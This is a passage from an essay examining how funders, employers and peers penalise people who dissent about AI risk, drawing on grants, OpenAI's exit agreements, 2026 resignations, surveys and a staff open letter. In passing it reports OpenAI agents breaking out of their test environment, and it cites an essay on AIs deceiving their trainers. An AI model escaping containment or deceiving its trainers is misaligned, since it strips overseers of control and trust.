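Habryka gave a fuller account on a podcast. His main claim, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), is that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could support. He says that even a good project had to carry an *obviously* low risk of embarrassment, because the staff did not know the donor's mind well enough to argue for anything doubtful. Habryka lost money by the decision, but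 the mechanism he describes is plausible. A grant-maker who must guess what will upset the donor, and who suffers for a wrong guess, will avoid projects that seem even slightly risky.

None of this was a penalty for becoming less afraid of AI. Habryka is among the more worried people in the community, and a rationalist with a p(doom) of 1% would have lost the same support. It wasn't quite a judgement of fit either, since that would assess the individual and this decision covered everyone in a category. A donor has every right to choose what he is associated with. But a researcher who has said nothing embarrassing then depends for her income on the behaviour of people she may not know, which gives her a reason to care what they say.

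### Paying people to disagree

But the same network of donors has also offered large sums to anyone who could show that it was wrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism held a contest in 2022 for critiques of the movement. In September of that year the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making project, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million.

The fund published its own estimates so that people could argue against them. It gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and it put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 15% if such AI came by 2070. The largest prizes were for arguments that moved those numbers a long way in either direction, so an essay showing that AI was nearly harmless could earn as much as one showing that it was nearly certain to kill everyone. Entries were due by 23 December, but FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, after the fund's staff had resigned.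 The fund never awarded the prizes, and we can't know whether anyone would have changed its 15% estimate.

Open Philanthropy took up the idea with less money. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked much the same two questions and divided $225,000 among six winning entries:

- $50,000 each went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour, and to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who looked at interest rates. People who expect either great riches or extinction have less reason to save, so rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. They had not risen much, and the three economists concluded that markets did not expect it within 30 years.
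- $37,500 each went to David Wheaton, who put the chance that an AI will by default deceive its trainers about its goals below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used comparable past events to set a starting estimate for catastrophe.
- $25,000 each went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view, and to Alex Bates, who argued that most plausible futures look safer than a single average risk suggests.

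At least five of the six argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many safety people believed. A funder that wanted only agreement would not have chosen them. Pope had been publicly attacking Yudkowsky's case that year, which did him no harm with these judges.

The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest said that they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they sometimes liked an entry because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected. They announced no change in any estimate, which may mean that the essays were good but not good enough to warrant one. Open Philanthropy awarded its prizes for quality, whereas the Future Fund promised its biggest prizes only if the fund changed its mind.

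A prize also covers only a few months of one person's work. The whole $225,000 is about a hundredth of Epoch's October 2026 grant, and nobody could plan a career around winning it. Someone in Ines's position learns from the contest that funders may read her arguments fairly, but not whether they would pay her salary for five years while she developed them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employers have more power than funders over people who own shares in the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned by staying long enough. Much of a researcher's pay at OpenAI came as equity.

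Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, had resigned the previous month because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to human-level AI. He refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued them at roughly $1.7 million.

The rule applied to a departing optimist as much as to Kokotajlo, but it burdened only people who had something critical to say, because an optimist gives up nothing by promising never to disparage a company he admires. The usual check is whether an uncritical leaver would have been treated the same way. Here the answer is yes, which wrongly suggests that the rule was neutral. The company put a penalty for criticism in everyone's paperwork, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing about it.

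Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign an exit agreement. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing them from their existing non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual.

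Kokotajlo was therefore no longer due to lose his shares, but he had expected to when he made his decision. If Altman's statement is right, no critic ever lost shares this way. The threat could still have kept people quiet, and nobody has published a count of those who had criticisms but signed anyway.

Anthropic also had a smaller embarrassment that summer, when one of its co-founders acknowledged on LessWrong that some departure agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. The co-founder said Anthropic would not enforce those promises against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

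### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. He planned to move back to Britain, become "invisible for a period of time" and study poetry. PC Gamer complained that the letter was vague and joked that perhaps his shares had just vested. Three colleagues who left around the same time stayed in or near the AI industry.

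The joke shows why it now matters to listeners when someone leaves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, two months before his shares would have vested, so he could say in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Axios contrasted him with people who had left before him, particularly from Google, after years in the job.

This addressed the suspicion that people at AI companies talk about extinction to make their product sound powerful. His OpenAI shares are not a reason to suspect him of this, because he had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and a general slowdown would hardly raise the shares' price.

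Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon lost his equity under a rule that applied regardless of what he said. A colleague who left after four months for a better-paid job at Google would have lost the same amount, and Coxon could have kept his shares if he had waited until November to resign and said the same things. He lost the equity for leaving early, and he chose to accept that loss. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, and that the change did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

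Jacob Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but that pressure to race forces people to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise reports that he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

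In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well and carried on because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers who stayed to use the moment to demand different conditions.

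Three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, had gone public by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

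The coverage that week mentioned no disciplinary action against either man, though companies have fired people for much less than telling the public that their product may kill everyone. Anthropic's official position, which Mint took from the Associated Press, was that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Anthropic's tolerance is real, but it is easier than it looks because its founders have said for years that AI might be catastrophic. Hubinger was not contradicting the company's position. He also defended Anthropic in the same post, writing that it was "trying its best", and NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models was low. Coxon accused the company of acting irresponsibly as he was leaving. A better test of Anthropic's tolerance would be an employee who made Coxon's accusation and stayed, or one who announced that the whole danger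 had been exaggerated and that the safety teams were a waste of computing power. No employee seems to have done either.

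## How large are these costs, and do they distort what people say?

Nobody has counted the people who lost a job, a home or a friend after changing their mind about AI risk. The public cases can't show how common such losses are, because nobody knows how many other people changed their minds and lost nothing. Distortion is a little easier to study. If people adjust the opinions they express to keep friends or funding, their public answers will differ from their private ones, and a few surveys give limited evidence about both.

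### What members say when someone asks them

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research non-profit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Transformer's list of the field's mistakes came from these interviews. The interviewer wanted the opinions that people share over lunch and never write down, and asked the experts for their own views without deferring to anyone. They disagreed with the standard picture of AI risk more than the interviewer had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose worried less about a takeover than about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she thought was about 5% likely. Three experts wanted to slow AI down, and one was explicitly against it.

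The interviewer did not raise every topic with every expert, so the eight who took neither side on the takeover story may have held any opinion on it. The share who rejected it could be anywhere from 2 in 17 (12%) to 10 in 17 (59%). Everyone interviewed thought AI posed at least some existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available, so people at both extremes were missing. The interviews are good evidence that the field is more divided than it looks from outside, but weaker evidence that people were hiding their doubts, since two of the doubters, Belrose and Alex Turner, were publishing theirs under their own names around that time.

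A forum poll from August 2025 has had a longer afterlife. When Holly Elmore wrote her farewell to effective altruism, a reader answered that only 5% of surveyed forum users wanted to accelerate AI. The figure comes from Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, who asked readers to place themselves on a 21-step scale. It ran from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI at all. Denkenberger reported the results as percentages of 39 votes, which convert neatly into people:

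| Position | Share | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safer American laboratory | 5% | 2 |

The 39% who wanted AI paused now or never built were 15 people, and the 5% who wanted it accelerated were two. Even if the 39 respondents had been a random sample of the forum's readers, the true share in favour of acceleration could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. They were not a random sample, and Denkenberger warned that it might be badly biased. In a later discussion, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the poll's author added that typical forum users don't necessarily represent the money, power or influence in the movement.

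When Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, commented a day after the poll opened, he could see that he was more favourable to acceleration than anyone who had voted so far. He had only chosen "no regulations, no subsidy", which he supported as a temporary policy. The two votes for acceleration must have come later. Anyone who wanted faster AI and opened the poll that weekend would have seen no votes more favourable to acceleration than Barnett's. Some may have left without voting, or there may have been very few such readers.

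The format also affected the result. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a parallel poll on LessWrong, let about 30 voters agree or disagree with each position separately. A global pause starting now got the strongest support, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

Denkenberger's second question, about what individuals may do, comes closer to measuring disapproval. Of the 27 people who answered, between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted capabilities work. So roughly a third of the voters would have had no objection if Ines had taken a job making AI more capable. The other two-thirds might have thought less of her, though that is much milder than ending a friendship over it.

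### What members think the others believe

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran two surveys in 2024 that bear more directly on whether people hide their opinions. About 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers answered. The company promised anonymity in its *Survey for alignment researchers*. It asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and then whether they thought their community did.

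AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists expected others to rate AI and existential risk 4.43 out of 5 as promising causes, but the actual average was 3.84. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the far future, although respondents had predicted that more than 40% would. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that most colleagues would consider safety research and capabilities work incompatible.

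In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, many people in a group privately doubt something they think the rest accept. Timur Kuran's thresholds imply that a doubter who overestimates how alone she is will be slower to speak. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar misjudgment in a forecasting tournament, where the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of it would be.

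Fear could produce these mistakes, but so could other things. AE Studio pointed out that the movement's funding matches the predicted priorities more closely than the real ones, so members may be guessing opinion from where the money goes. Members also overestimated how much others valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5 among the effective altruists. It's hard to see why anyone would be afraid to say that hard work matters too, so people evidently misjudge their own community for reasons unrelated to punishment.

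AE Studio's survey of effective altruists also left out people doing technical alignment work, who presumably rate AI risk highly. If respondents were predicting the views of the whole movement, this exclusion may explain part of the gap. In a forum exchange about the surveys, AE Studio responded to the suggestion that it had reached less committed members, who care more about present-day causes, by saying that almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged.

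### Months of argument, little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whether worried people and sceptics can persuade each other. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

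The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. Each of the two groups had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried group consisted of experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives these median answers:

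| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group's median moved by about a fifth of its starting value, although the worried group's fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by only 0.02. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's case well. Both expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mostly about what would follow, and how fast.

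Social pressure is one possible reason people didn't change their estimates. A forum commenter argued that the stakes were uneven, because members of the worried group are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by going from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. The worried participants had also joined on the recommendation of people at the field's largest funder, which was paying for the project. However, the institute's published data list participants under aliases, which hides their identities from strangers but probably not from colleagues who spent eight weeks on calls with them.

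Both groups said that learning whether their peers had changed their estimates would tell them a lot. That can be sensible, since a friend who has studied the question may have noticed something they missed, but people who were conforming would give the same answer.

Karger and colleagues favour an explanation that doesn't depend on belonging to a community. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. This fits the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The 2023 study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

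In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did, at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. But across the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions showed no relation to beliefs about existential risk, so these results don't show that the worried side had better judgment all along.

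*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is the latest evidence on whether people who mostly don't depend on either camp change their minds, and it shows them gradually taking AI more seriously. In April and May 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would matter by 2040, a question the same people had answered about nine months earlier. On a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The question was about impact, not danger, and nearly 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The survey also closed two months before OpenAI's agents broke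 out of their test environment.

### Who is missing from the numbers

Surveys of a community can understate these losses, because the people who lost the most may have left quietly. Suppose 20 members stop believing that AI is dangerous, and ten of them lose a job or a close friend as a result. Eight of those ten leave, as do two of the ten who lost nothing. A researcher who surveys the ten doubters still in the community will find that two of them, or 20%, suffered a serious loss, when the true figure is 50%. People who have left rarely read the forums where researchers recruit, so asking for more volunteers there won't correct the error.

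Public complaints push the estimate up, because someone with a story to tell is more likely to write an essay than someone who published a doubt and got a few polite comments. *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* says that fear was the only thing still keeping its author from contributing. The author did not fear any particular reply, but found taking part too much trouble because so many people had come to fear one another. In the discussion that followed, a member said they had mostly seen people receive criticism well, and wondered whether the two had been looking at different parts of the community. This member was mostly thinking of criticism that was private, concerned tactics or avoided naming anyone, and expected more defensiveness towards public criticism of people, organisations or values. Both were probably right about what they had seen.

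People choose their communities, which is a problem for almost every figure in this section. Suppose 1,000 people come across the safety community online, and 100 of them already think AI may kill everyone. If 50 of those 100 join, along with five of the 900 who disagree, 91% of the members will be worried before anyone has pressured them. The same holds for a start-up whose founders hire from among Marc Andreessen's readers. Recruitment alone would therefore produce near-unanimity in a survey of either group.

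An older survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reported median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions about AI and existential risk that safety and strategy researchers were asked. Those figures seemed high compared with some other surveys of broadly similar people. A commenter thought the most likely explanations were that people with high estimates had been more willing to respond, or that something about this survey had made people more willing to give high numbers. The first would be selection and the second might include pressure, but the published answers weren't enough to tell them apart.

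### Experiments that could tell pressure from selection

A researcher could recruit one group of members and randomly give half of them an anonymous form and the other half a form stating that their names would appear beside their answers. Because the forms are assigned randomly, selection can't explain a difference between the halves. If 15% of the anonymous half wanted faster AI and only 5% of the named half did, that would be strong evidence that some people keep that opinion to themselves.

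Such a study would need about 140 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Among the 39 people in Denkenberger's poll, the same difference would be roughly three people against one, which could easily be luck. Recruiting enough people seems feasible, since AE Studio recruited around 375 by offering to donate $40 to charity for each of them. At that rate, 280 participants would cost $11,200. Researchers could also give both forms to the same people some months apart, in random order, to learn which individuals changed their answers. However, people tend to remember their earlier answers and repeat them to look consistent.

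People in a small field may find it hard to believe that a survey is anonymous. Someone who reports that she is 34, studies deception in AI systems and lives in Berkeley has almost identified herself. Survey researchers can address this with a list experiment. Half the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI should arrive sooner". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agreed with the sensitive statement, but nobody knows which people did. This method is less precise than asking directly. If answers typically vary by one statement, chance alone will shift the difference by about 0.12 with 140 people in each half, enough to hide an effect of 0.1. Reducing that to 0.03 would take more than 2,000 people in each half, which may be more than the field could supply.

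Another test is to compare what people say before and after they leave a safety organization. If a researcher's stated p(doom) is 40% in her last month at a safety non-profit and 5% a month after she leaves, with no important news in between, she was probably overstating it before. But she may have left because her opinion had already changed, and her new colleagues may also influence what she says. Private estimates recorded every year while she was still a member would be better evidence than any interview afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already questions the same people repeatedly, so the method exists, though most of the expense would be in keeping in touch with those who quit.

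No one seems to have run any of these studies on either camp.

### Size and direction

The public cases do allow a rough limit on one kind of loss. Jaime Sevilla, Ben Garfinkel, Nuño Sempere, Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose, Alex Turner and Katja Grace all argued under their own names that the danger was smaller or less certain than many of their peers believed. None of them mentioned losing a job or a grant over it in those essays and discussions. If *r* is the chance that such a person does lose one, the chance that seven in a row don't is

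(1 − *r*)⁷.

That comes to 48% if *r* is 10%, 21% if it is 20%, and 5% if it is 35%. So a risk much above a third is unlikely, but a risk of one in five would fit the record, and few people would call that safe. This upper limit applies only to people like these seven, most of whom had a reputation or an unusual employer. Someone who expected to lose her job would have been less likely to publish, so the risk for an unknown researcher may be higher.

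The people in or near the safety community who have described the heaviest losses had not become less afraid of AI. Elmore lost a circle of friends after demanding more than her community would, and Carla Zoe Cremer lost friends and mentors over a paper about how the field was run. Both had attacked particular people's choices, which fits the forum member's guess about what makes people defensive.

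Any distortion of stated risk estimates in the safety community would be upwards, because members risk social penalties for expressing doubt. AE Studio's results are consistent with that but don't establish it. Social pressure might instead soften what members say about AI companies' conduct. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed seemed to support pausing or slowing AI, yet Elmore and Daniel Kokotajlo describe colleagues who hesitate to say so where it might offend friends or limit their opportunities. A member under both pressures would overstate the danger and understate what she wants done about it, which outsiders could reasonably find puzzling.

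Among accelerationists, the distortion would make people understate danger, and there is even less data to measure it. None of these surveys sampled e/acc accounts or the founders Andreessen's firm invests in. Marta's p(doom) of 5% matches the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023, so more of her colleagues may share her view than she thinks.

If both distortions exist, they push the camps' public positions further apart than their private ones, but they are unlikely to account for most of the disagreement. If every worried participant in the 2023 study had stated double their private estimate, and every sceptic half of theirs, the two groups' private medians at the start would have been 12.5% and 0.2%. The worried group's median would still have been more than 60 times the sceptics'.

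## What lowers the cost of dissent without ending accountability?

Jacob Coxon resigned alone in September 2026. About six weeks earlier, on 28 July, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies had together signed a milder statement of concern, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon do AI research itself, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

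### Signing together

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* soon reported 1,293.

A joint letter that is published only if enough people sign can get around the thresholds that keep people quiet. In the earlier community of 100, 20 loyal doubters stayed silent because too few others were speaking, but each would have spoken if 29 others had. Suppose an organiser privately asks all 30 doubters to sign and promises to publish only if they all do. Each would then appear beside 29 others, so all 20 would sign even though their thresholds haven't changed.

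Signing with many others also helps protect critics from their employers. If a company could dismiss up to three critics, chosen at random, before the rest of its staff revolted, a lone critic would certainly be dismissed. Each of 13 critics would face a 23% chance of dismissal, and each of 350 a chance of under 1%.

Those are roughly the sizes of two real groups. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which objected to agreements that stopped them voicing concerns. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous, including every signer who still worked at OpenAI. In 2026 about 350 OpenAI employees signed the new letter, nearly all under their own names. Besides being fewer, the 2024 signers were accusing their employers, while the 2026 signers asked the government for something their employers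 also wanted.

Somebody still has to approach the first signers before there are many others to hide among, and word can get out. Bloomberg reported that the 2026 letter was circulating before it was published. Outsiders can take on some of this risk. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a small group, a year earlier.

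A letter's wording also has to be acceptable to its most reluctant signers. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the wording for the turnout. People could sign without wanting a slowdown now, using the word "pause", or endorsing any particular view of extinction.

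Nate Soares of MIRI thought this made the letter too soft. He suspected that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean AI systems breaking out of test environments, while many signers were thinking of machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, because a word like "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

The letter shows that over a thousand insiders want the option of slowing down, but not how many want to use it. In Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause." An employee who does want one can sign the letter too, but she still has to say on her own that she wants a pause.

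The mild wording helped people with accelerationist friends. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy admitted that signing "won't sit right with everyone, particularly my accelerationist followers", and promised to fight any permanent pause. Marta, the engineer whose colleagues admire Marc Andreessen, could tell them much the same.

### What the companies' endorsements changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior people at Meta and Google also signed, but Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

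A company's endorsement protects employees who sign, since a manager can hardly discipline someone for agreeing with the company. It also makes each signature less informative. By Glenn Loury's reasoning, listeners learn most from statements that could harm the speaker, so a Google employee's signature is better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's.

An early count that thezvi reproduces points the same way, with LinkedIn supplying the staff numbers:

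| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

People who are more worried about AI risk may choose to work at Anthropic, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the boss's approval. But nine in ten employees did not sign, which suggests that nobody there had to sign to fit in. If most of the staff had signed, an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had reason to worry that her name was missing.

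The endorsements also changed whom the letter was meant to persuade, since the signers were no longer asking their employers for anything. A reader of thezvi's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, and doubted that this one would influence Washington. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that such letters give officials cover to act.

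### Writing without a name

Anonymity removes the penalty instead of spreading it, as long as it holds. Ines could post her doubts from a new account and still have breakfast with her housemates, but in a small field there is a real risk that someone would work out who she was. Suppose 400 people nearby work on AI safety. If her post reveals that she works at a non-profit (half of them), studies deception (one in ten) and trained as a physicist (one in four), only about five people fit.

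Anonymity also takes away what readers need to judge a dissenter. They can't ask an unknown author about her record, and a lobbyist could have written the same post. The anonymous critics of effective altruism had this problem in 2023 when a researcher asked them for examples.

A pseudonym that someone keeps for years preserves more accountability, because readers can look back at what its owner got right. It also gives others more reason to identify the owner, as *Forbes* did when it named Guillaume Verdon as the person behind Based Beff Jezos. Sometimes a pseudonym provides little anonymity. An OpenAI employee known as roon signed the 2026 letter with a real name, and the organisers printed "roon" because they thought it was cooler.

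The 2024 letter combined the two approaches, since seven named signatories vouched for six anonymous ones. A forum moderator could similarly confirm that an anonymous poster is a safety researcher. But the moderator would then know the poster's identity, which influential people might want, and such people have already pressured Oliver Habryka over posts on LessWrong.

### Terms agreed in advance

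Much of the quarrel over Mechanize was about what Epoch's staff owed its donors, and nobody seems to have written those obligations down. A funder and a grantee could agree on one page of terms before the grant is paid. The terms would let the grantee publish any conclusion, including that the funder is wrong, without losing the current grant. They would also list prohibited uses of the work, such as selling unpublished test questions to an AI company.

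Anthropic gave Joe Carlsmith something like the first half, since he needs its approval only for what he writes about his work there. Epoch now does part of the second by warning on its funding page that its work may help advance AI, so a donor who has read the warning can't easily claim betrayal later.

Vague grant terms would be worse than none. A grantee who has to act "in keeping with the funder's mission" can't tell which opinions are forbidden, because the funder decides afterwards. Even good terms cover only the current grant, and the funder can still turn down the next application. Written promises also need someone to enforce them, as the long argument over OpenAI's charter shows.

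A cooling-off period limits what someone may do for a while after leaving a job. Senior American officials, for example, may not lobby their old department for a year, but they can work in the industry and speak freely in public. A forecaster could similarly agree not to sell to AI developers for a year after her grant ends.

This might help sceptics get hired. In the earlier example, a funder had reason to reject a sceptical forecaster who would bring 10 units of benefit but had a 12% chance of leaving to do 100 units of harm. Suppose the harm comes entirely from inside knowledge, and half of that knowledge goes stale every six months. After a year's wait the harm falls to 25 units, and the funder's expected gain is

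10 − 25 × 0.12 = 7.

A sceptic who accepts a limit on what she does later makes it safer for a funder to support her and for others to let her think and say what she likes now.

If the harm comes from her talent, waiting only delays it. Somebody also has to pay her during the year, and the price could be high, because investors valued Mechanize at $500 million one year after its launch. In California, where much of the community lives, courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining or founding a competitor, so a Berkeley non-profit would mostly have to rely on her word. The rule should cover what she does with unpublished data and contacts, whichever way her views have moved. If it applied to people leaving for a start-up but not to people leaving for a pause campaign with the same data, it would penalize one opinion.

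### Legal protection for staff

American law gives AI employees less protection than many of them would expect. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state whistleblower laws protect people who report legal violations. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no violation to report. The paper's example is a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the July break-out and told the government, and it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

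California's SB 53 specifically protects warnings about AI, but only where the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon might have qualified only for his last week at Anthropic, after he moved to safety research.

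Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it remained pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

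Retaliation would still be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers still at the company notice.

These laws would do little for most of the people in the earlier sections. They protect warnings of danger, so they wouldn't cover a researcher at a safety non-profit who announces that the danger is small. They also can't restore lost friendships or the shares an employee gives up by resigning.

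### Friends and income elsewhere

Ines can reduce her risk without anyone's permission. Ties outside the community limit the damage one essay can do to her life, and savings give her time to find other work. If she spends $5,000 a month and has saved $60,000, she has a year. A funder could offer similar security by promising six months' pay to any grantee who leaves after a change of mind, in either direction. That would cost less than a new grant and would show that the funder meant what it said about open inquiry.

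But independence also helps people who behave badly. A founder with rich backers and friends elsewhere can ignore the community's opinion whether she honestly doubts its views or has broken a promise to it.

### Where disapproval is fair

Few of the promises in this dispute are legally enforceable. Suppose a founder would gain 50 units by breaking one but lose 60 because people she cares about would respect her less. She keeps the promise, but she would break it if her friends never held anything against anyone. The next donor would notice, and would either hire a lawyer to make promises enforceable or fund only people whose loyalty is beyond question. Dissenters would be among the first to lose from that, so they benefit from a community that still disapproves of broken promises.

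Distinguishing between belief, speech and action helps to show what people should be accountable for. Disapproving of a belief achieves little, because people can't choose what convinces them and a penalty only changes what they admit. A funder may still decide that someone no longer suits a job, but it can give her notice and thank her.

Speech calls for counter-arguments, but readers can also fairly disapprove of a writer who invents data, hides a financial interest or states an estimate she doesn't believe. By this standard, someone who repeats a 40% risk estimate at dinner while privately believing 5% deserves more criticism than someone who publishes the 5% estimate.

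An action can deserve disapproval because the person broke a commitment, or knowingly let others rely on one, or because the action puts other people in serious danger. The danger argument depends on the estimate of risk that the two sides dispute, so a critic should check whether she would say the same about a friend who shares her fears and does similar work. People who condemned Mechanize while congratulating friends on jobs at Anthropic need to explain the difference, and "he doesn't share our fears" is a complaint about his beliefs rather than his actions. Holly Elmore passes this check, because she has attacked both Tamay Besiroglu and Carlsmith. Her criticism is less proportionate, though, because "traitor" condemns more than the act.

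### When an argument speeds up AI

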